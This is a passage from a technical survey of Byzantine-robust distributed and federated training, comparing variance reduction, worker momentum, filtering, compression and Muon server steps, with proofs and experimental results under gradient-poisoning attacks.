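If the worker draws y = 5, the message is −3.9 + 4 − 1 = −0.9, and the other two examples give the same result. The worker then overwrites the stored gradient of the example it drew. The cancellation is exact here because the three losses have the same curvature and the worker stored all three gradients at the same model. In general, some noise remains, and its size depends on how far the model has moved since the worker stored its gradients. As training settles, the model moves less and the noise tends to zero, whereas momentum with a fixed β always leaves a fixed share of the noise.

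Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, combined SAGA with the geometric median and called the method Byrd-SAGA. They bound the expected squared error of the geometric median by

(2(n − f)/(n − 2f))² · (average gradient noise + average squared distance of the honest workers' true gradients from their mean)

The factor in front equals the upper bound on κ that later work gives for the geometric median, about 7.1 at n = 20 and f = 4. Storing gradients reduces only the noise. For strongly convex losses and any f below n/2, Wu and colleagues proved that Byrd-SAGA converges geometrically to a neighbourhood of the optimum, with the remaining distance shrinking by a constant factor each round.

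The main drawback is memory use, because each worker stores one gradient per example. With 6,000 images and a network of 80,000 parameters, that is 480 million numbers, or about 2 gigabytes. With a million parameters, it is 24 gigabytes.

The proven rate is also worse than the known rate of SAGA on a single machine, even when the workers have identical data and none are Byzantine, as Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*. They trace this to the analysis of SAGA, which relies on unbiased gradient estimates (correct on average). Robust aggregators generally return biased estimates, so replacing the geometric median with another rule would not solve the problem.

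### Momentum without the lag

Momentum-based variance reduction, which Cutkosky and Orabona introduced in 2019 for ordinary training, needs no table of gradients. Each worker computes the gradient of the same mini-batch twice, at the current model and at the previous one, and sends

mᵢ(t) = gᵢ(x(t)) + β · ( mᵢ(t−1) − gᵢ(x(t−1)) )

This equals the plain momentum message plus β times the change in the mini-batch gradient, which brings the old average up to date. Suppose β = 0.9, there is no noise, and the worker's running average is 1.0, the true gradient at the previous model. If the true gradient has fallen to 0.5, the worker sends 0.95 under plain momentum and 0.5 + 0.9 · (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.5 under the corrected rule. With noisy gradients, the message still averages over past noise, but it no longer goes out of date as the model moves.

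Without the lag, workers can average over more rounds for a given step size. Karimireddy and colleagues analysed this rule in 2021 for workers with identical data. According to Gorbunov and colleagues' comparison of rates, it needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reduce the gradient's length to ε, whereas plain momentum needs 1/ε⁴. After T rounds, the squared length therefore falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), so reducing it a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000.

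This requires the worker to compute two gradients per example and store a copy of the previous model. The proof also requires each example's gradient to change smoothly with the parameters, whereas the theorems for plain momentum require this only for the gradients of average losses. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) extends the 1/ε³ result to workers with different data. Its method, Byz-VR-DM21, has an error floor of 32κG² on the squared gradient.

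### Occasional full passes over the data

Gorbunov and colleagues' own method, Byz-VR-MARINA, periodically recomputes exact gradients. The server keeps an estimate ĝ of the honest gradient, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends ĝ to the workers, along with the result of a random draw that comes up "full" with a small probability p.
2. Every worker updates its copy of the model: x ← x − γĝ.
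3. In a full round, each honest worker sends its gradient over all its data. In any other round, it draws a mini-batch and sends only the change in that batch's gradient between the old model and the new one, which the server adds to ĝ.
4. The server applies a robust aggregator to the results to get the next ĝ.

Full gradients contain no noise. In the other rounds, all honest workers start from the same ĝ, so their messages differ only as much as their gradients changed during one step. The aggregator's additional error is therefore proportional to the squared length of the last step. The standard inequality for the decrease in the loss contains a negative term of the same form that can offset this error, so the proof also works with biased aggregators.

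With identical data, the squared gradient falls as 1/T. If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the excess loss falls to zero at a geometric rate. The theorem does not need the limit σ² on gradient noise that nearly all momentum theorems assume.

Suppose each worker has 6,000 examples and uses batches of 60. If the probability of a full pass in each round is p = 60/6,000 = 0.01, a full pass happens every 100 rounds on average. Full passes then add an average of 60 gradient computations per round, and the mini-batch differences add about 119, so a worker does about three times the work of plain SGD. The method is impractical if a single pass over the dataset takes days, and a full pass is impossible if the data arrive as an endless stream.

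The table compares the guarantees when honest workers have the same data.

| Update rule | Error after T rounds | Cost to each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Worker momentum | Squared gradient of order T^(−1/2) | One running average |
| Momentum-based variance reduction | Squared gradient of order T^(−2/3) | Also the previous model and two gradients per example |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | Squared gradient of order 1/T | The previous model, two gradients per example and occasional full passes |
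| Byrd-SAGA | Geometric, for strongly convex losses only | One stored gradient per example |

When the workers' data differ, Byz-VR-MARINA has a proven floor of 24c(f/n)G²/p, where c is the constant in the 2021 definition of a robust aggregator. For an aggregator with coefficient κ, this is 12κG²/p, or 1,200κG² in the example. The factor 1/p may be a weakness of the proof, since the floor of Byz-VR-DM21 does not have it.

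Byz-VR-MARINA is permutation-invariant, but it has no error floor when all workers have identical data. The proof that permutation-invariant methods must have an error floor does not apply because it assumes a fixed noise level, whereas Byz-VR-MARINA reduces the noise through full passes over the data and shrinking gradient differences.

### Excluding workers that drift

Workers can also keep the plain gradient as their update rule while the server tracks each worker's history. ByzantineSGD (2018) does this for convex losses. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to neural networks and other non-convex problems with SafeguardSGD.

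Both methods rely on a constant bias adding up faster than an honest worker's errors. Over t rounds, the honest worker's errors add up to about σ√t, while a bias of b per round adds up to bt. If b = 0.1σ, the two totals are equal after 100 rounds, at 10σ. After 10,000 rounds, the honest worker's total is about 100σ and the biased worker's is 1,000σ.

SafeguardSGD adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds. It picks as a reference any worker whose sum lies within a threshold of the sums of more than half of all workers. It then permanently excludes every worker whose sum is more than two thresholds from the reference, and averages the gradients of the rest. The threshold grows with the square root of the window's length. To stay below it, a Byzantine worker must limit its bias to order σ divided by that square root. For a window of 10,000 rounds this is about 1 per cent of σ,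 whereas the A Little Is Enough attack typically uses a bias of about one σ.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that the gradient's length falls to ε in a number of rounds of order

(f²/n² + 1/n) / ε⁴

The corresponding factor for worker momentum is f/n + 1/n. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the factor is 0.11 for momentum and 0.02 for SafeguardSGD. As long as f is below √n, the Byzantine workers do not change the order of SafeguardSGD's training time. Its better rate requires the error of every honest gradient to stay below a fixed cap, or at least to have very thin tails. This is a stronger assumption than the bounded variance that the momentum theorems need. SafeguardSGD can also find approximate local minima, and so escape saddle points, if the server uses two windows and adds a little random noise to each step. The bound on the number of rounds is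 then larger by a factor of d, the number of parameters.

Permanently excluding workers is riskier than using worker momentum when workers hold different data. The proof that SafeguardSGD never excludes an honest worker assumes that all honest workers have the same true gradient. If one hospital's true gradient differs from the others' by 0.1σ because it treats a rare disease, its gradient sum drifts as fast as an attacker's with a bias of 0.1σ, and the server eventually removes the hospital permanently. A threshold loose enough to keep the hospital would also keep the attacker. With worker momentum, the aggregator may discount the hospital in many rounds, but the hospital counts again whenever its gradients come closer to the rest.

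Under SafeguardSGD, a machine that sends bad gradients for an hour and then recovers may be permanently excluded. With momentum, the effect of those gradients shrinks by a factor of β each round. Exclusion is more attractive if an attacker controls the same machines throughout and cannot register new ones, because an excluded worker can do no further harm.

### Normalised steps and heavy-tailed noise

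Most theorems for plain momentum exclude losses such as x⁴, because they assume a fixed limit on the curvature. From x = 3 with a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves to −7.8 and then to about 182. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* replaces the fixed limit with one that grows with the gradient:

curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁ · ‖gradient‖

Workers in its method, Byz-NSGDM, send ordinary momentum. The server aggregates the messages, divides the result by its length and multiplies it by γ, so every step has length γ. With γ = 0.1, a model at x = 3 would move to 2.9. To leading order, such a step lowers the loss if the error in the aggregated momentum is less than half as long as the true gradient.

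*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* proves that the gradient's length falls as T^(−1/4) to a floor of 4κG. This corresponds to T^(−1/2) for the squared gradient, the same rate as plain momentum. This κ comes from a version of the κ inequality that uses distances instead of squared distances, so its values are not comparable with the usual ones. Replacing the ordinary length with a matrix norm would give a Byzantine-robust variant of the optimiser Muon.

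A normalised step does not shrink near a minimum, so the server has to reduce γ. The theorem uses γ = γ₀/(T + 1)^(3/4), which is about γ₀/1,000 for 10,000 rounds. The model can then travel only about 10γ₀ in total, which may be too little if training starts far from a good solution.

Gradient noise can also be heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are common enough for the variance to be infinite. Bounds that contain σ² are then useless. Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, assume only that the average of ‖gradient‖ʰ is finite for some h between 1 and 2. Each worker shortens any gradient longer than a threshold before adding it to its momentum, and the server takes normalised steps. The part of the error that shrinks with training is of order

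T^(−(h−1)/(3h−2))

For h = 2, the exponent is −1/4, as for Byz-NSGDM. For h = 1.5, it is −1/5, so halving this part of the error takes 32 times as many rounds rather than 16 times. The floor is of order √κ·G. The guarantee holds with high probability for a single run, whereas a bound on the expected error would allow an occasional disastrous run. The difference matters to anyone who can train a large model only once.

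Tao and colleagues state the same guarantee for a version in which workers shorten the momentum instead of the gradients, but the proof for this version has a gap. One of its lemmas implies that momentum becomes small as β approaches 1. If a worker's gradient is always 1, its momentum approaches 1 for any β, yet with h = 2 and β = 0.99 the lemma would limit the momentum's mean square to 0.01. The proof for shortened gradients does not use this lemma.

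### Compressed messages

Workers with slow connections often send only some of the entries of each gradient. Random sparsification keeps k of the d entries and multiplies them by d/k, so that the message is correct on average. Keeping a tenth of the entries adds noise with a variance of up to nine times the squared length of the gradient, and an attacker can hide false messages in that noise.

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a method called RoSDHB. In each round, the server randomly chooses one set of gradient entries for all workers to send, so two honest workers with equal gradients still send equal messages. The server keeps a separate running average for each worker and aggregates these averages. This preserves the benefit of worker momentum without requiring workers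 to store their momentum, but the server must store n running averages.

For exact gradients, Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the squared gradient of order

(d/k) / (T(1 − κB²)) + κG²/(1 − κB²)

The proof must handle noise that grows with the gradient, which earlier momentum theorems excluded. Compression slows training but does not raise the error floor. The theorem does not guarantee less total traffic, because sending a tenth of the entries multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by ten. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, smaller messages sometimes fully offset the extra rounds. The theorem does not cover mini-batch noise, but it only requires κB² to be at most 1/7, a looser condition than the 1/56 in Ruan and colleagues' momentum theorem.

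Byz-DM21, the simpler of Li and colleagues' two methods, does cover mini-batch noise for any batch size. It also lets workers send only the largest entries of a message. This is often more effective than sending a random selection, but it introduces a bias because small entries might never reach the server. To correct this, the worker and server both keep a record of what the worker has sent, and the worker sends the largest entries of the difference between its momentum and this record. An omitted entry stays in the difference until it is large enough to send. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) had already combined this technique with ordinary momentum in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*.

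Byz-DM21 smooths each worker's gradients twice, taking a running average of the running average. Li and colleagues prove that this roughly halves the noise variance when β is close to 1. The second average also doubles the average age of the gradients, from 9 to 18 rounds at β = 0.9. Ordinary momentum with β = 0.95 has nearly the same noise and an average age of 19, so double momentum has little advantage in reducing noise. It helps with compression instead, because at β = 0.9 a new gradient enters the message with a weight of only 0.01, so the message changes more smoothly from round to round and there is less to compress. In the theorem, the squared gradient falls as T^(−1/2) to a floor of 32κG², and the terms that depend on compression shrink faster than the leading term.

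### Nesterov momentum at the server

Nesterov momentum gives the newest gradient more weight than ordinary "heavy-ball" momentum does. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) apply it on the server, after aggregation, so that phones taking part only occasionally do not have to store anything. They were the first to prove a convergence bound for this combination on non-convex losses.

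The bound does not show that momentum speeds up training. Momentum without the factor 1 − β multiplies the effective step size by 1/(1 − β), so a fair comparison uses the same effective step size s for all methods. Their theorems then give

2Δ/(ρsT) + φ · Mc₂s/ρ

where Δ is the initial excess loss, M is the greatest curvature, and ρ and c₂ depend on the aggregator and the attack. The factor φ is 1 for plain steps. At β = 0.9, it is 17.2 for Nesterov momentum and 19 for heavy-ball momentum. Nesterov momentum therefore has a better bound than heavy-ball momentum, but plain steps have the best bound of the three.

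The theorem also assumes that the aggregated gradient always points broadly in the right direction, an assumption that can fail near a minimum. Without it, Xu and colleagues obtain an additional floor proportional to κ(σ² + G²). This floor still includes the gradient noise, which is unavoidable on some problems when the server smooths only the aggregator's output.

The experimental results look better than the theoretical ones. On MNIST without an attack, Nesterov momentum needed 24 MB of communication per worker to reach 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 MB for heavy-ball momentum and 80 MB for plain SGD, all at a step size of 0.01. Since both momentum methods also used a β of 0.95, their effective step sizes should have been almost equal. If the heavy-ball code included the factor 1 − β, its steps would have been 20 times smaller, which might explain the gap.

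### Local steps and sampled clients

The theorems above assume that each worker sends a message after every step. In federated learning, a worker often takes several steps on its own data before sending the total change in its model. This reduces communication but makes the honest workers' messages differ more from one another.

Two honest workers with losses x²/2 and (x − 2)²/2 start at x = 1 with a step size of 0.1. After one step, their models are at 0.9 and 1.1. After ten local steps, they are at about 0.35 and 1.65, because each worker has moved most of the way to its own minimum. The spread of the honest models has grown from 0.01 to 0.42, and an aggregator with κ = 0.33 may be wrong by 0.37 instead of 0.06.

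Smaller local steps avoid most of this. With ten steps of 0.01, the spread is about 0.009, close to that of a single step of 0.1. Each message also averages the noise of ten mini-batches, as a larger batch would. More local steps can therefore help against Byzantine workers if the step size is reduced proportionally, but the model then progresses no further per round than with one large step. Gupta and colleagues leave the analysis of local steps with RoSDHB to future work.

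Long local training can cause errors even without an attacker. If the second worker's loss is 3(x − 2)²/2 instead, the average loss is lowest at x = 1.5. But if both workers train to their own minima, at 0 and 2, their models average to 1.

Federated systems also usually use only a random sample of clients in each round. Suppose 20 per cent of a very large population of phones is Byzantine. If the server samples ten phones, at least half of the sample is Byzantine in about 3 per cent of rounds, and no aggregator can guarantee a useful result in those rounds. If it samples 50, at least half are Byzantine in about two rounds per million. The server has to set f above the average number of Byzantine phones in a sample, because the actual number varies.

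Sampling weakens methods that rely on a worker's history. If a phone takes part once in 100 rounds, the gradients in its running average at β = 0.9 are about 900 rounds old on average. A filter such as SafeguardSGD would take 100 times as many rounds to collect the same evidence about each phone.

Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that a variant of Byz-VR-MARINA can be robust even when only some clients take part. The server limits the length of the gradient differences that workers send. An honest worker's difference is no longer than the greatest curvature of its loss times the distance the model just moved, so a suitable limit leaves honest messages intact. The limit also bounds the damage from a round in which most of the sampled clients are Byzantine.

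## Controlled experiments that vary update rule and aggregation rule

According to the convergence proofs, worker momentum should remove the error floor caused by gradient noise but not the one caused by heterogeneity. The proofs' constants are too loose to predict how much this improves a real model's accuracy. Experiments can measure the improvement by training the same model with several combinations of update rule and aggregation rule while simulated Byzantine workers attack it. They must vary both rules to show whether the benefit of one depends on the other.

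### Worker momentum against server momentum

In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues set out to show that training is more robust when the workers compute momentum than when the server does. Their 2021 version reports on 736 settings, each run five times for a total of 3,680 runs, and covers six defences and two attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation.

The 2021 results focus on settings where the attack lowered a run's highest accuracy by at least 20 per cent. Worker momentum raised the highest accuracy in all of these settings, and in more than 60 per cent of them it recovered at least 20 per cent. Highest accuracy is a generous measure because it reflects only the best moment of each run. An operator could find that moment only with clean test data, which the server usually lacks.

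According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, the main weakness of the earlier defences is that they need gradient noise to be small compared with the gradient. Krum's original guarantee, a 2017 theorem, has such a condition and does not cover training runs that violate it. Krum may still work in those runs, because the condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. But the theorem does not explain why, and an operator with a similar model cannot rely on it.

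Later theory depends less on this condition. When 11 of 25 workers are Byzantine, deriving Krum's guarantee from the κ inequality allows a variance about 120 times as high as the original proof does. Convergence theorems that use the κ inequality hold at any noise level, though more noise raises the error floor or lengthens training.

### Each defence with and without the other

Karimireddy and colleagues varied both the aggregator and the amount of worker momentum. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. The aggregators were the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping. Five workers were Byzantine under label flipping, bit flipping (a fault that reverses the gradient) and A Little Is Enough. For inner-product manipulation, they used 11 Byzantine workers to make the attack stronger.

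Momentum generally sped up training and improved accuracy with every aggregator, and it helped most against the two time-coupled attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost all combinations. Under both time-coupled attacks, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy reached without an attacker. Some of these comparisons rest on only two repetitions.

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested centred clipping without momentum, using thresholds τ of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. Accuracy was good and hardly depended on τ. But a threshold of 1,000 would probably almost never shorten a gradient in a network of this size, and centred clipping that shortens nothing is plain averaging. The good accuracy at that threshold may therefore be due to a mild attack rather than to clipping. Baruch and colleagues had already found that averaging withstands small biases better than several robust rules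 do.

The experiments in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* cover more combinations, with over 1,512 settings and five runs of each:

- **Data and workers:** 15 workers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with one to seven of them Byzantine, and 25 for CIFAR-10, with five or 11 Byzantine
- **Momentum:** β = 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999
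- **Aggregators:** six that meet the paper's definition of resilient averaging and two that do not
- **Attacks:** A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, sign flipping and label flipping

With five Byzantine workers, combining a resilient aggregation rule with momentum (β = 0.99) gave about the same accuracy as training without an attacker, under all four attacks. Without momentum, the resilient rules failed against some attacks, most clearly A Little Is Enough. Momentum could also fail without a resilient rule. Comparative gradient elimination, one of the two non-resilient rules, discards the f longest messages and averages the rest, so an attacker can evade it by keeping its messages short. On CIFAR-10, this rule did equally badly at β = 0 and β = 0.99.

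Centred clipping, the other non-resilient rule, gave inconsistent results. Raising β to 0.99 protected it against A Little Is Enough but made it much worse against label flipping, although it could do well at β = 0.9. A likely reason is that the right clipping threshold, τ, depends on β. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β when workers send running averages, because the honest messages then lie closer together. An operator who changes β therefore has to reset τ too, which the median and the trimmed mean do not require.

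The theorem in the same paper does not cover these successes. It sets β = √(1 − 24γM), where M is the greatest curvature of the loss. The CIFAR-10 runs used γ = 0.25, so β = 0.99 would match the theorem only if M were about 0.003. The penalty on large weights in these runs contributes a curvature of about 0.01 by itself. Worker momentum thus works with much larger steps than the proof allows, at least on these tasks.

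Both groups of experiments also favoured momentum. The honest workers drew their data from the same distribution, so almost all of the disagreement between their gradients was noise, the part that momentum can reduce.

### Separating noise from heterogeneity

Ruan and colleagues designed experiments in 2026 to separate the two sources of disagreement. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and varied two settings independently. The first was the batch size, which was either one image or 64. Increasing it from one to 64 divides the noise variance by 64 and leaves each worker's true gradient unchanged.

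The second was how they divided the images. They drew each worker's share of the data from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, with parameter α. At α = 0.1 the proportions are very uneven, so workers hold mostly different digits. At α = 10 they are fairly even, so all workers hold a similar mixture.

Worker momentum reduces the spread caused by each worker's random sampling (σ²), but not the spread caused by differences between workers' data (G²). Suppose half of all images produce a gradient of +1 and the other half −1, and each worker uses one image per round. If every worker holds an even mixture, its messages vary between +1 and −1, so σ² = 1 and G² = 0. If half of the workers hold only the first kind and the rest only the second, each worker sends the same value every round, so σ² = 0 and G² = 1. Without momentum, the server receives about the same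 collection of numbers in any one round in both cases. With worker momentum at β = 0.9, the spread falls to about 0.05 in the first case and stays at 1 in the second.

Ruan and colleagues compared training with and without worker momentum under four aggregators: Krum or Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. The baseline used momentum and plain averaging over only the honest workers, which no real server could do. The results without an attacker follow.

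| Setting | Main source of disagreement | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 64, α = 0.1 | Heterogeneity | Clearly below the baseline | Also below it, with almost no improvement |
| Batch of 1, α = 10 | Noise | Far below the baseline | About equal to it |
| Batch of 1, α = 0.1 | Both | Below the baseline | Better, but still below it |

Momentum therefore closed the accuracy gap caused by noise but not the one caused by heterogeneity, as the theorems predict. Every worker was honest, so the robust aggregators caused all of the accuracy loss in these runs.

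Only the last of the three settings was also tested with attackers. Ruan and colleagues made four of the 17 workers Byzantine and used three attacks: label flipping, sign flipping and A Little Is Enough. Momentum improved both the loss and the accuracy under every attack, but a gap to the baseline remained. A second set of runs, with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, batches of four and α = 0.5, showed the same pattern. Every attacked run had both noise and heterogeneity, so attributing the remaining gap to either one relies on the runs without an attacker and on the theory.

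In a separate experiment, Ruan and colleagues used a one-parameter problem and an artificial aggregator whose squared error was always κ times the spread of the messages. They set κ to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and gradually raised B², the part of heterogeneity that grows with the gradient. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² in which training worked. The condition κB² < 1 puts the limits on B² at 20, 10 and 5. The results confirm the formula for an aggregator that always makes the largest error its κ permits, but real aggregators usually make smaller errors.

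### What Muon does to the aggregated momentum

The experiments so far change the workers' messages or the aggregator, and the server then takes a plain step. Malinovsky and colleagues keep both defences fixed and change the server's step. Their method, Byzantine-Robust Muon, adapts Muon, a 2024 optimiser now popular for training language models.

Most parameters of a neural network form matrices, one or more per layer, and the gradient for each matrix has the same shape. Any such matrix stretches some input directions more than others, by factors called singular values. Muon keeps the directions of the momentum matrix but sets all its singular values to 1, and the result is called "orthogonalised momentum". If the momentum is USVᵀ, where S is the diagonal matrix of singular values, Muon steps along −UVᵀ.

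Suppose the aggregated momentum for a small layer is a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. The next table shows how four kinds of server step transform it, before the server multiplies by the step size and subtracts.

| Server step | First row | Second row | Stretch of (1, 1) | Stretch of (1, −1) |
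|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Normalised SGD | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Sign | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Normalised SGD changes the length of the step but keeps the two-to-one ratio. The sign method uses only the sign of each entry, and in this example it loses the second direction completely. Muon moves equally far in both directions.

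Computing the singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. The textbook version replaces a matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Successive iterations take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. Very small singular values need more iterations to get close to 1. Malinovsky and colleagues use five iterations and do not certify how close the result is to exact orthogonalisation.

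In the Byzantine version, the server applies a robust aggregator to the workers' momentum and orthogonalises the output. An attacker can then influence the step's direction but cannot increase its length.

Orthogonalisation could also help the attacker, because it enlarges weak directions. Suppose the honest momentum has stretch factors of 4 and 0.1, and a small bias changes the second to −0.05. A plain step hardly changes, but Muon now takes a full-sized step the wrong way in the second direction. This does limited damage, because the loss changes little along that direction. To first order, the loss now decreases by 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 per unit of step size, instead of 4 + 0.1 = 4.1.

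The theory follows the same reasoning. Malinovsky and colleagues measure gradients by the sum of their singular values, which equals the rate at which an exact Muon step lowers the loss. For losses that may have many local minima, they prove that the average gradient in this measure falls towards a floor. Worker momentum reduces the noise part of the floor, and the part that remains is

4aG / (1 − 4aB)

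Here G and B bound the honest workers' heterogeneity in the new measure, and the factor a bounds the aggregator's error relative to the average distance between honest messages. In this form, a cannot in general be below 1/2, however few workers are Byzantine. The guarantee therefore requires B to be below 1/2, and the floor is at least 2G. Converting ordinary noise to the new measure can also multiply that noise by the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension, which is about 23 for a 512 × 512 matrix.

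The same theorem covers normalised SGD and sign updates, each with its own norm. Without Byzantine workers, all of them converge at the rate T^(−1/4) that earlier work proved for normalised momentum. The theory gives no reason to expect Muon to resist attacks better than the others, so the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### One aggregator, four server steps

The main experiments trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. They used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine in the attacked runs, and split the data unevenly, with α = 0.1. In every run, the honest workers used momentum with β = 0.9, and the server averaged the messages in random pairs and took an approximate geometric median of the averages. The methods being compared differed only in the server step.

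The strongest attack in this comparison, which Malinovsky and colleagues call adaptive, takes the mean of the honest messages and shifts each parameter in the direction opposite to its sign, by 0.45 standard deviations of those messages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten classes and five runs.

| Server step | No attack | Mimic | Adaptive attack | Loss under the adaptive attack, in points |
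|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised SGD | 49.0 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| Sign | 54.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| Muon | 88.0 | 84.3 | 74.0 | 14.0 |

Muon led by more than 30 points in all three columns. It also led with ViT-Tiny, a different type of network with 5 million parameters, reaching 47.1 per cent under the adaptive attack compared with 35.0 for the sign method.

But most of this lead was already there without an attack, because the other methods had learned much less in 500 rounds. Muon was 33.7 points ahead of the sign method without an attack, 35.3 points ahead under mimic and 32.7 under the adaptive attack. Under the adaptive attack, Muon lost 14 points and the sign method lost 13, although Muon lost a smaller share of its accuracy. The runs without an attacker also split the training data among 25 honest workers instead of 20, so these losses do not measure the effect of the attack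 alone.

The averages also hide large failures on individual classes. Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4 per cent without an attack to 25.1 per cent under the adaptive attack, with large differences between runs. Plain SGD, normalised SGD and the sign method stayed below 7 per cent on their worst class under every attack. An average of 74.0 per cent would therefore not be a success for an operator who cared about one particular class.

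Heterogeneity again made the defences less effective. With eight Byzantine workers using inner-product manipulation, Muon reached 69.1 per cent at α = 0.1, 86.9 at α = 1 and 90.1 at α = 10. Pairing the messages adds to the difficulty here because the 25 messages form 12 pairs and one single message, so eight false messages can corrupt eight of the 13 groups, more than half.

### Better training or better resistance

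To separate the two explanations for Muon's lead, Malinovsky and colleagues started two methods from the same well-trained model, which they had trained with Muon for 500 rounds without an attack. They continued for 200 rounds with either Muon or a step that rescales each layer's momentum to a comparable length but keeps the ratios between its singular values. The second method therefore lacks only the orthogonalisation. When started from scratch, it had reached 50.8 per cent without an attack, compared with 88.6 per cent for Muon.

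One attack was the adaptive attack at 30 times its earlier strength. In the other, the attackers sent −5 times the honest mean. The figures are averages over ten pairs of runs.

| Condition in the last 200 rounds | Rescaled step | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Strong adaptive attack | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Strong sign flipping | 82.4 | 85.0 |

When both methods start from the same point, Muon loses only 0.8 points less than the comparison method under the adaptive attack (95 per cent interval −0.4 to 1.9, so the difference may be zero) and 1.9 points less under sign flipping (0.6 to 3.3). Most of the gap of more than 30 points in the main experiment therefore reflects better training. But this control covers only the end of training. An attack may do more harm early on, when the model has more left to learn, and a method that gets through that stage quickly could have a real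 advantage.

Muon's advantage seems clearer against AdamW, a widely used optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. With ViT-Tiny and no attack, the two were almost level, at 66.5 per cent for Muon and 64.7 for AdamW. Muon fell to 25.3 and AdamW to 18.0 under the strong adaptive attack, and to 31.7 and 21.5 under strong sign flipping. Muon lost 5.6 points less than AdamW under the first attack and 8.4 points less under the second, and neither interval includes zero.

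The workers sent momentum in the Muon runs and raw gradients in the AdamW runs, so worker momentum alone could explain the difference. A fair test of the server step would give both methods the same messages.

The language experiments help to show which feature of a server step matters. Malinovsky and colleagues trained a model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for 1,200 rounds with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. They measured perplexity per byte, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely bytes.

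| Server step | No attack | Strong adaptive attack | Strong sign flipping | Rise in the loss under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 | 0.334 |
| Normalised SGD | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 | 0.046 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 0.039 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 0.033 |

The last column gives the increase in log perplexity, the loss that training minimises. The increase for plain SGD was seven to ten times as large as for the other three, which differ little from one another. All three largely prevent the size of the aggregated message from affecting the size of the step. That seems to account for most of the resistance here, and orthogonalisation seems to add little. The figures for plain SGD are less reliable, because its best step size was the largest one tested and a larger one might have worked better.

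### More momentum is not always better

Malinovsky and colleagues also varied the workers' β while keeping Muon, the aggregator and the adaptive attack the same.

| β | Average age of the gradients, in rounds | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 82.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 74.0 |
| 0.97 | 32 | 51.0 |

At β = 0.9, the value used in the main comparison, worker momentum gained less than a point over sending raw gradients. A smaller β gained nine points and a larger one lost 22, although β = 0.99 had worked well in the 2022 experiments on resilient averaging.

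Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The workers here held very different data and used batches of 128 images, so noise caused less of their disagreement and momentum had less noise to remove. Muon's steps also keep their full length throughout training, so the model keeps moving and old gradients go out of date quickly. Malinovsky and colleagues chose the step size at β = 0.9 and kept it for the other values. The convergence proofs pair a higher β with smaller steps, so β = 0.97 might have done better with a step size tuned for it.

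### Attacks strong enough to separate the aggregators

Most of the attacks in the main comparison were mild. Its version of the A Little Is Enough attack shifted the messages by 0.1 standard deviations, whereas Baruch and colleagues had used up to 1.5. In all twelve comparisons under the mild attacks, plain averaging did at least as well as the geometric median.

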